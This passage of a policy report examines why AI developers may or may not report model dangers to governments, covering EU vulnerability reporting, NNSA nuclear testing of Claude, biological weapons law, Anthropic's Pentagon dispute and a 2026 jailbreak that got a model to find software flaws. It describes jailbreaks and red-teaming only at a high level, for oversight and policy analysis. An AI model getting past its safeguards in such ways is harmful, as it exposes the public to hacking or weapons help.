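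The platform did not accept voluntary reports at launch, so the laboratory in the router example could not have used it to warn the authorities early. ComplexDiscovery also noted that the Act's fines, which can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, appear to apply only from December 2027. Until then, a manufacturer that fails to report seems to risk little under the Act itself. These accounts describe the launch, so they do not show how many flaws manufacturers have reported since or whether the reports have helped anyone.

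### The experts' open letter

The European Commission's first draft, from 2022, also had a 24-hour deadline. In October 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text, dozens of security experts from companies, universities and campaign groups wrote an open letter against it. Their argument had five premises:

1. Manufacturers can seldom fix a flaw within 24 hours, so dozens of government bodies would in effect have a live list of unpatched flaws.
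2. Those bodies could do little with the list to protect people.
3. Governments could use it for intelligence or surveillance. The draft did not forbid this, and almost no EU country had transparent oversight that would reveal it.
4. Hackers could steal the list, as they had stolen secrets from very well protected organisations. Even without technical details, knowing that a flaw exists can be enough for a skilled person to find it.
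5. Early reporting would disrupt work between manufacturers and researchers. Manufacturers might welcome fewer reports, and researchers might send fewer, if each one set off a round of government notifications.

The second premise is the weakest. A national team can't write the patch, but it can tell hospitals to disconnect a device that criminals are already attacking. Cary and Del Rosso's point about detecting attacks before a patch exists also counts against this premise.

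The fourth premise is sound, but the EU's list would be much shorter than the one Gold Eagle might hold. Recorded Future counted 104 exploited zero-days in 2025, or about nine a month. If makers took a month on average to patch them, the EU's list would contain about nine unpatched flaws at a time, compared with thousands in the earlier illustration for Gold Eagle. Each would still be valuable, because somebody has already shown that it can be exploited. AI also strengthens the experts' point about missing details, since a person who knows which product has a flaw can use a capable model to look for it.

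The experts were right that the draft did not address intelligence use. A defender of the law could answer that a flaw already under attack has little value as a secret, because others know about it and the maker is working on a patch. That reduces a spy agency's temptation to exploit the flaw but does not remove it, since many users install patches late.

The signatories asked legislators to delete the duty or to change it. The table compares their main requests with the final Act.

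| Request | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Ban agencies from using or sharing reports for intelligence, surveillance or offence | Not adopted |
| Require reports only once a remedy is public, within 72 hours of its release | Not adopted: the first report is due within 24 hours, with or without a remedy |
| Exempt flaws that only good-faith researchers have exploited | Adopted |

The legislators responded to some of the experts' worries in other ways. The early warning need not contain technical details, manufacturers can mark information as sensitive, and national teams can delay sharing reports. The Act requires strict security for information about flaws with no remedy, and only those who need to know may have access to it.

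The Act's preamble treats an exploited flaw as a threat to the whole EU market because most products are sold in every member country, which is an argument for telling all the national teams quickly. It also says that flaws found without malicious intent, for example in testing to improve security, should not be subject to mandatory reporting. The Commission had proposed that ENISA alone receive the reports, but national governments wanted their own teams to receive them, and sending them to both was a compromise.

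The preamble does not explain why there is no ban on intelligence use. One likely obstacle is that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so governments might have resisted an EU law restricting their intelligence agencies. But legislators could still have restricted what the national teams may pass on, since the Act already regulates how those teams share reports. The EU law's "need to know" rule only limits who sees a report, so the law is weaker here than the US Act of 2015, which lists the permitted uses.

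ENISA does not spy, but some national cybersecurity bodies have close ties to agencies that do. Sweden moved its National Cyber Security Centre into its signals intelligence agency in 2024. No public evidence shows that any European agency has exploited a report under the Act. If one did, the manufacturer would be unlikely to find out, because the Act does not require national teams to tell manufacturers who has read their reports.

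## Nuclear and biological knowledge in AI models

Developers also worry that AI models could help people build nuclear or biological weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, tests models for nuclear-weapons knowledge and also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA has much less to gain than the NSA from exploiting a developer's report, although its two jobs look just as hard to combine.

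### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

In April 2024, NNSA experts began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had been tested in one before. That October, a presidential memorandum told the NNSA to develop a way to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, in close coordination with the NSA and CAISI's predecessor.

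An AI company can't easily test what its model knows about nuclear weapons alone. The US government reads the Atomic Energy Act as making information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it. The company's testers would lack the secret facts they need to judge the model's answers, and might break the law by passing on an accurate answer.

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, to spot people seeking help with nuclear weapons. Anthropic described how they made it:

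1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment.
2. The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated test prompts and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the results, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

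FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic invented more than 300 test prompts because it did not want to give the government its users' conversations and the NNSA could not share its secrets.

The NNSA told Anthropic what to look for, so the most sensitive knowledge in this project went from the agency to the company. In the router example it goes the other way, because the laboratory gives the government a working attack.

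#### What the test figures mean

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all its mistakes were missed harmful prompts, these figures reveal what share of the prompts were harmful:

(1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 73%

A set of about 300 prompts would then have contained only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80, so the test can't rule out a 1% false positive rate.

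A 1% false-positive rate would matter a lot in real use, where few conversations are dangerous. If 100 out of a million conversations were attempts to get help with a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about Middle East news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no detection or error rate for real traffic.

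Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and an expert on nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises her argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so a model that was never trained on nuclear secrets cannot reveal them. This was a reasonable doubt about the classifier's value in 2025, but it is weaker now because AI models have since found encryption weaknesses that nobody had published, and a model might also work out parts of a weapon design from public physics. If Khlaaf is right, however, the NNSA had even less to exploit, because the model could not produce anything the agency did not already know.

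#### Developments since the announcement

Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that now has a programme on nuclear risks called the *AI-Nuclear Workstream*.

In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is not publicly known how the review ended or whether the partnership's joint testing continued.

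Anthropic's public safety documents now concentrate on weapons other than nuclear ones. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none specifically for nuclear weapons, and gives no reason. The company may think the difficulty of getting enriched uranium or plutonium protects the world better than a lack of technical knowledge does. It may also have results from testing its models' nuclear knowledge that it can't publish.

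Some members of Congress want to make the government's testing of AI models for nuclear risks permanent. A bill introduced in July 2026 would create a programme at the NNSA to test the most advanced models. The national laboratories would look for models that generate sensitive nuclear information or bypass their safeguards, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

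### Why the NNSA has little to exploit

A report is useful to an attacker only if it provides something the attacker lacks. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and had 3,748 warheads in its stockpile in 2023, so the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) would learn nothing from a model that could explain how to build a basic bomb.

The same model could do the United States great harm if others used it to learn about nuclear weapons. The NNSA's duties include denying adversaries "weapons-usable material, technology, and expertise", according to the Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal 2027. The people who maintain U.S. nuclear weapons share that aim, because the weapons are worth more to the United States when fewer other countries have their own.

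Mitigation also does not weaken the weapons side. A patch stops the NSA from exploiting a software flaw, but if Anthropic blocks questions about bomb design, this has no effect on American warheads.

The NNSA is not neutral, though. An agency that wants to keep nuclear knowledge from others may prefer a filter that blocks too much, because false alarms mostly affect students and reactor engineers rather than the agency. This could bias its judgement towards excessive caution rather than exploitation.

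This argument also depends on the country. A government that wants a nuclear weapon and has none could learn a lot from a report about a model that can describe how to build one.

### Cases where a model offers the NNSA something new

#### Weapon design

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) already has nuclear weapons, but it wants to design and build them faster. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), NNSA administrator Brandon Williams wrote that a government AI programme called the Genesis Mission would help to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. He also wants "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already planned.

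Williams gave the example of Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. Scientists designed it with a commercial frontier model and made it partly by 3D printing. Williams did not name the model or give figures for the time or money saved. The project is good evidence that the NNSA wants advanced models for weapons work, but only modest evidence that AI can improve the weapons themselves, because Aires Tide is a test vehicle rather than a warhead.

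A capability report could therefore help the NNSA decide which model to buy, which would give it the same conflict of interest that the NSA has as a customer. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, when Trump's order came in February. The developer has a commercial interest too. In August 2025, Anthropic listed its nuclear safeguards work alongside its $200 million Pentagon deal and its supply of Claude to Livermore as evidence of its support for national security.

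The NNSA can use a model for weapons work without putting the public at risk, because the developer can supply the agency with a separate version and still block weapons questions from everyone else. According to Williams, the laboratories' licence came with safeguards configured for national security work, and the model ran on classified computers cut off from outside networks.

A conflict could arise if the developer instead removed nuclear information from the model's training data, because the laboratories' version would also have less nuclear knowledge. The NNSA might oppose the removal, though it could also make up for the loss by training the model on its own classified data.

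#### Foreign nuclear programmes

The Department of Energy (2025) told Congress that AI could improve American detection of foreign nuclear programmes, or help adversaries conceal them. Suppose a developer reports that its model can find hidden enrichment plants by comparing satellite images with shipping records. The NNSA would have a reason to keep the method secret, because a country that knew about it could hide its plants better.

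Keeping the method secret resembles keeping a software flaw secret, but it mainly exposes the country with the hidden plant, not the public. It also deprives other governments and international inspectors of a method they could have used themselves.

#### Suspicious users

A developer that runs a nuclear classifier learns which of its users are asking about weapons. An intelligence agency would like to know this, and might prefer that the developer leave a suspicious user's account open so officials could watch what the person asks next. Blocking the account would protect the public sooner but end the surveillance.

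This is close to an equities decision, and it is the clearest way a nuclear report could create a conflict like the NSA's. There is no public evidence that it has happened. Anthropic used invented prompts to keep its users' conversations out of the testing, but that does not show what the company would do if it found a real attempt.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention allows

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. If a model becomes able to replace those experts, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers. Such a list would help officials prepare, but also anyone who wanted to build the weapon.

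The United States has no lawful offensive programme that could use the list. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibits such programmes for all its members. Article I has two parts:

- Members may not develop, make, keep or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".
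- They may not develop, make, keep or acquire weapons, equipment or means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, whether work with a pathogen is legal depends on its purpose and on whether the type and amount of the pathogen fit that purpose. The article does not ban any pathogen outright, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

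Cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to detect, and the convention has no inspectors. Members are meant to send each other annual declarations about their biodefence work, but many do not. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining, partly disguised as civilian research. The ban removes an agency's official reason to exploit an AI incident report, but some governments may not obey it.

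### The American projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that the United States had been secretly studying biological weapons by building parts of them. They described three projects:

| Project | Agency | Work | Stated defensive purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | Built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet | To learn how well it spread germs |
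| Bacchus | Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Built a small germ factory from equipment on open sale and made a harmless substitute for anthrax | To learn whether terrorists could do this unnoticed |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had made | To find out whether the American vaccine worked against it |

Officials defended all three as protective research. Bacchus is the easiest to defend, because it made no dangerous germ. Jefferson involved a dangerous germ, but a small amount to test a vaccine fits the first part of Article I fairly well.

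Clear Vision is the hardest case. The second part of Article I does not mention protective purposes, and government officials disagreed about whether the bomblets violated it. Defenders could argue that the CIA's copies were not "designed" for hostile use, since nobody meant to attack anyone with them. But a country with an offensive programme would also test how well its bomblets spread germs, and would find the results just as useful. The United States had not included the projects in its annual declarations, so other countries could not ask about them beforehand.

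The arms control expert Jonathan Tucker argued in *Arms Control Today* in 2004 that making new germs to assess the threat could create the very dangers the research was meant to prevent. Other governments might suspect an offensive programme and begin similar work, or somebody might steal the results. The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American army biodefence scientist, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in autumn 2001. However, a National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from.

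An AI developer's report could lead to the same dispute. Suppose a model proposes a change that might let a virus evade a vaccine. Health officials need to know whether the threat is real before they pay for a new vaccine, but the most direct test is to make the modified virus. Researchers could often learn enough from computer models, harmless relatives of the virus or isolated pieces of it. An agency that went straight to making the whole virus would give outsiders good reason to doubt its purpose, particularly if it did the work in secret.

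AI could make such disputes more common because a model can propose far more hypothetical threats than American officials had to consider in the 1990s. They had only a few to study, which came from Soviet and Russian research.

### How the domains compare

The table compares the incentives of the US agencies most likely to use each kind of report.

| Subject of the report | Does the agency already have the capability? | Is offensive use lawful? | Does a fix destroy the offensive value? |
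|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Often not: each new flaw may open a new target | Yes, for authorised foreign operations | Yes, wherever users install the patch |
| Encryption weakness | Unknown | Yes, for foreign intelligence | Only for future messages |
| Model's ability to hack | Partly: a model can add speed and scale | Yes, for authorised foreign operations | Restricting public access does not, but giving defenders the model can |
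| Nuclear weapon design | Yes, though a model may speed up new designs | The United States may lawfully keep and improve its weapons; the laws of war limit their use | No |
| Biological weapon | It has defensive expertise but no declared weapons | No | Partly: a vaccine can blunt one germ, but blocking the model would not stop a state laboratory |

The conflict is most serious for software flaws, because a report can give the agency a capability that it lacks, may lawfully use and would lose if somebody fixed the flaw. The conflict is weaker for nuclear design. Developing nuclear weapons is lawful, but the agency already has the knowledge and gains little by leaving the danger in place. For biology, most of the protection comes from the legal ban on weapons, which works only to the extent that outsiders can tell defensive work from weapons work.

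However, a report that seems to be about a nuclear danger may really be about a software flaw. The Frontier Model Forum warned that AI might help people sabotage nuclear facilities. Much of that danger comes from flaws in the software that controls the equipment, and governments have exploited such flaws. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that it was an American and Israeli operation. A developer that found a similar flaw might report it to the NNSA as a nuclear danger, but the NSA and Cyber Command would have the same reasons to keep it secret as with the router.

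## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the decision to report

The US government may be a customer of a developer that reports a danger of any kind, and it has the power to damage that developer's business. In 2026 it used that power against Anthropic twice. In February it blacklisted the company over limits on military uses of its models, and in June it restricted two new models after Amazon found a way past the safeguards of one of them. Only the June action followed a report, but both showed other developers that a disagreement with the government can hurt their business.

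### The two limits on military use

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The relationship went well at first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

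Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. The dispute was therefore not about hacking, since the terms would have let an agency use Claude to help break into a foreign ministry's router.

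The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used its model. A purpose limit written into a contract would have the same weakness.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very serious, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

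The Pentagon objected to a company having a say in military decisions. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

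Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told defence contractors to stop doing any business with the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never applied the designation to an American business. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

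### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| Court | Law | First ruling | Main ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 26 March: blocked the ban for the time being | 27 August: for Anthropic |
| Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

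In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic kept a back door into its models. It later retreated from this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its only remaining argument was that it had lost "trust" in Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

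Lin concluded that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She pointed out that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards.

The D.C. Circuit majority took the Pentagon's fears more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the same court refused to suspend the designation in April, it stressed that judges should not manage how the military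 obtains AI during a war.

Because the two cases concern different laws, Anthropic's win in California did not remove the designation under the 2018 Act. The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. After similarly split rulings in the spring, MeriTalk reported that other agencies could continue to use Claude, and that contractors could continue to use it outside defence work.

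Neither case is over. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expected the court to agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

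The dispute arose because Anthropic refused a contract term and criticised the government in public, not because it reported a danger. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could worry a developer that has something to report. If the Pentagon may exclude a supplier because it fears that a model won't follow instructions, a developer that reports its model ignoring instructions gives the Pentagon evidence for excluding that developer.

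### The NSA's exception and the eight other suppliers

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but it has used versions of Mythos during the dispute, which DiMolfetta attributes to "carveouts" with the company. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the June restrictions. Lin noted in August that the government was discussing further work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas. So a developer whose model the agencies badly want may suffer less than the government's threats suggest, but a smaller developer could not count on an exception.

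The Pentagon has also reduced its dependence on any one developer. On 1 May it announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). He added that one partner had not wanted to work with the Pentagon in the way the Pentagon wanted.

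The Pentagon has disclosed very little about the terms. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to Hegseth that Congress knew only that the agreements allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked whether the Pentagon had offered the eight companies any terms it had refused Anthropic. She also cited a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to give way. The public therefore cannot tell whether any of the agreements limits what the Pentagon may do with a supplier's reports. But each company now has business to lose, and the Pentagon can replace any of them more easily.

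### The June restrictions on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Within days, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify software flaws it should have refused to look for. Amazon told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on an unrelated call with White House officials, and they sent him to the treasury secretary. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

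The next day the government told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes, a source at the company told Axios. That evening the Commerce Department banned all foreign nationals from accessing the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

There is good evidence that the jailbreak prompted the restrictions, because both sides have publicly linked the two. Anthropic wrote at the time, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. But in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic stated that the directive came after the government learned of Amazon's report. According to Reuters, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had acted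 "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's side denies that it refused. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said that officials had given it no details of what to fix.

The jailbreak may not have been the only cause. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises *Washington Post* reporting that officials had considered restrictions before Fable came out. They were worried about which organisations had Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. The NSA was reportedly already pushing for emergency export controls. If this is right, Amazon's report gave officials an occasion to impose restrictions that some of them already wanted.

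The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Administration officials told Fox Business that it unlocked the more powerful model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, the critic of Gold Eagle, read Amazon's report at the company's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. However, Fortune (2026) relayed a report from Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would help explain their hurry, though the suspicion comes from unnamed sources.

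Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted them after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

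Anthropic said it would give the government earlier access to important new models, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and take part in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. No statute requires these reports, but after June, if Anthropic failed to make some of them, it could lose the right to sell its best models.

### A developer's choice

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a developer has found something dangerous and is deciding whether to tell the government. It considers the following:

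- V, the value of the help it would receive, such as expert testing
- p, the chance that somebody discovers the concealment if it says nothing, and F, the penalty it would then face
- L, the ordinary cost of reporting, such as staff time and delay
- q, the chance that an agency exploits the report, and E, the loss this would cause the developer
- r, the chance of retaliation, and R, its cost

Silence costs the developer pF on average. Reporting brings in V but costs L + qE + rR on average. The developer therefore reports when

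V + pF > L + qE + rR

With the invented figures V = 2, p = 0.3, F = 10, L = 1, q = 0.1, E = 20, r = 0.1 and R = 15, the left side is 2 + 3 = 5 and the right side is 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5, so the developer reports. If q rises to 0.2, the right side becomes 6.5 and the developer does not report.

With these figures, the developer decides not to report once q exceeds 0.125. A developer can think exploitation very unlikely and still not report, because the loss would be so large. If q is 0.2, the government could restore the incentive to report by making discovery more likely, but p would have to rise from 0.3 to more than 0.45.

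The developer's decision depends on its own estimate of q, because it cannot observe the true value. An agency that never exploits reports but keeps its rules secret may therefore get no more reports than one that sometimes exploits them. E should include only the harm that the report adds. The NSA already uses Mythos and can find out for itself what the model does, so it may learn little from a capability report about Mythos. It could learn much more from a report about an unreleased model, or from a report that includes a working attack.

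In 2026, Amazon found the Fable jailbreak within days, which suggests that p is high for a released model that many companies are testing. For an unreleased model, p is lower because only the developer's staff and a few testers could reveal the problem. Lutnick's conditions that year raised F for Anthropic.

Their effect on r depends on whose account of June is right. If the government acted because Anthropic would not fix the problem, a developer that reports a jailbreak along with a fix has little to fear. If a minor jailbreak was enough to get a model banned, every developer has a reason not to report its own, because no developer knows how to prevent jailbreaks completely. One unnamed person told Axios that the lesson for companies was not to "screw with the White House". A company could respond to that lesson by reporting everything or by hiding problems from the White House.

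The model leaves out conscience. A developer that cares about the public would include in V the harm its warning prevents, and in E the harm that exploitation does to other people. The model also treats r as a matter of spite, but a well-meant ban on a dangerous AI model would hurt the developer just as much.

#### Late and vague reports

A developer can also report late. In the router example, the laboratory could tell the manufacturer at once but wait for the patch before telling the government. By then, the flaw would be of little use to a spy. Suppose the government's help is worth only 0.5 at that point, L and rR are unchanged, and there is a 0.3 chance that officials notice the delay and impose a penalty of 2.5. The late report has a value of 0.5 − 1 − 1.5 − 0.75 = −2.75. The table compares the three choices.

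| Choice | Value at q = 0.1 | Value at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full report at once | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| Report after the patch | −2.75 | −2.75 |
| Silence | −3 | −3 |

When q doubles, the best choice changes from a full report to a late one. Distrust could therefore do harm without reducing the number of reports, because the government would learn of the flaw too late to warn hospitals that use the router.

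A developer can't wait for a patch before reporting a capability, because no patch removes it. The developer could instead send a vague report, saying that its model is "improving at cyber tasks" without the test results or the attack code. This would give an attacker less to work with, but it would leave defenders unsure what to prepare for.

A developer can even avoid learning about a danger, which leaves it with nothing to report to the government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. They suggest that developers may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence.

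### Contracts and candour

The evidence about contracts is indirect. Nobody has published figures on how many dangers developers reported before and after the February dispute, or compared developers that have Pentagon contracts with those that don't. No developer has said publicly that it held back a report for fear of exploitation or punishment, and one that did so would have little reason to admit it.

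Contracts may discourage candour partly because a supplier has more to lose. A report that a model is dangerous or unreliable can delay a sale, and the February dispute showed that the Pentagon was willing to go far beyond cancelling a contract. According to the undisputed facts listed in Lin's order, the government's actions had chilled speech. But that finding concerns public debate about AI, and a company afraid to criticise the Pentagon in the press might still warn it privately about a dangerous model.

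The opposite view is that working ties make reporting easier. A company with cleared staff knows whom to call, and it can discuss secret details with officials and hear what they already know about a threat, which raises V. Jassy's warning supports this view, since it came up during a call that Amazon and the White House had already arranged. He spoke even though Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had just become a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks. But he was reporting a weakness in another company's model, and Anthropic bore the penalty, so his call is weak evidence of whether Amazon would report a danger in one of its own models.

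The encryption findings are a better test, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reported dangers that their own models had found. OpenAI had one of the May agreements, while Anthropic was suing the department to which the NSA belongs. If contracts strongly discouraged candour, OpenAI should have been more reluctant to report, and if good relations were essential, Anthropic should have been. Both say they reported promptly. Two companies are too few to settle the question, and Anthropic had promised closer cooperation at the end of June, so it may have felt it had little choice but to report.

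Punishment may even have made Anthropic more open with outside researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that after the June restrictions, it created a channel through which anyone can report hacking jailbreaks of Fable without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Its programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons still requires one. They think outside pressure explains the difference, not the severity of the dangers. Anthropic launched the channel as part of its settlement with the government, so it may reflect scrutiny more than the company's own choice.

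#### The proposed Defense Department scheme

A House subcommittee proposed a formal route for such reports within the Pentagon. Its draft for the annual defence bill, released on 27 May 2026, would have the defence secretary appoint an official to collect and act on reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could make protected reports. Incidents would include any event in which an AI system could foreseeably cause unintended harm, even if it had caused none, so the scheme would also cover some capability reports.

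*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (Brown, Joe and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, warned that the program could backfire because contractors might hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if those models became subject to broad reporting. This is a prediction by lawyers who advise contractors, not a finding about how contractors behave. But it fits the model of the decision to report, because an employee or subcontractor could report a problem that the developer would rather keep to itself. The developer could avoid this risk by showing the Pentagon only finished models, and the Pentagon would then learn of some dangers later than it does now.

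Brown and colleagues also thought the draft offered less protection for reporting than contractors might hope for. Under the draft, someone who reports in good faith will not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". The word "alone" leaves the Pentagon free to act for any other reason. After reading a report, an official could conclude that the contractor was careless or uncooperative and give that as the reason for dropping it. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon gave loss of trust as its reason, and the two courts that examined it disagreed about whether that was enough.

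## Separating the agency that receives reports from the agency that attacks

Under the House draft, reports about dangerous AI would go to an official of the department that runs both the NSA and Cyber Command. A government could instead send the reports to a body that neither spies nor attacks, or it could let one agency both receive reports and carry out attacks, under rules that separate the two jobs. Several countries have tried one of these approaches for reports of software flaws, and American aviation has used a separate recipient for safety reports since the 1970s.

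### The American merger

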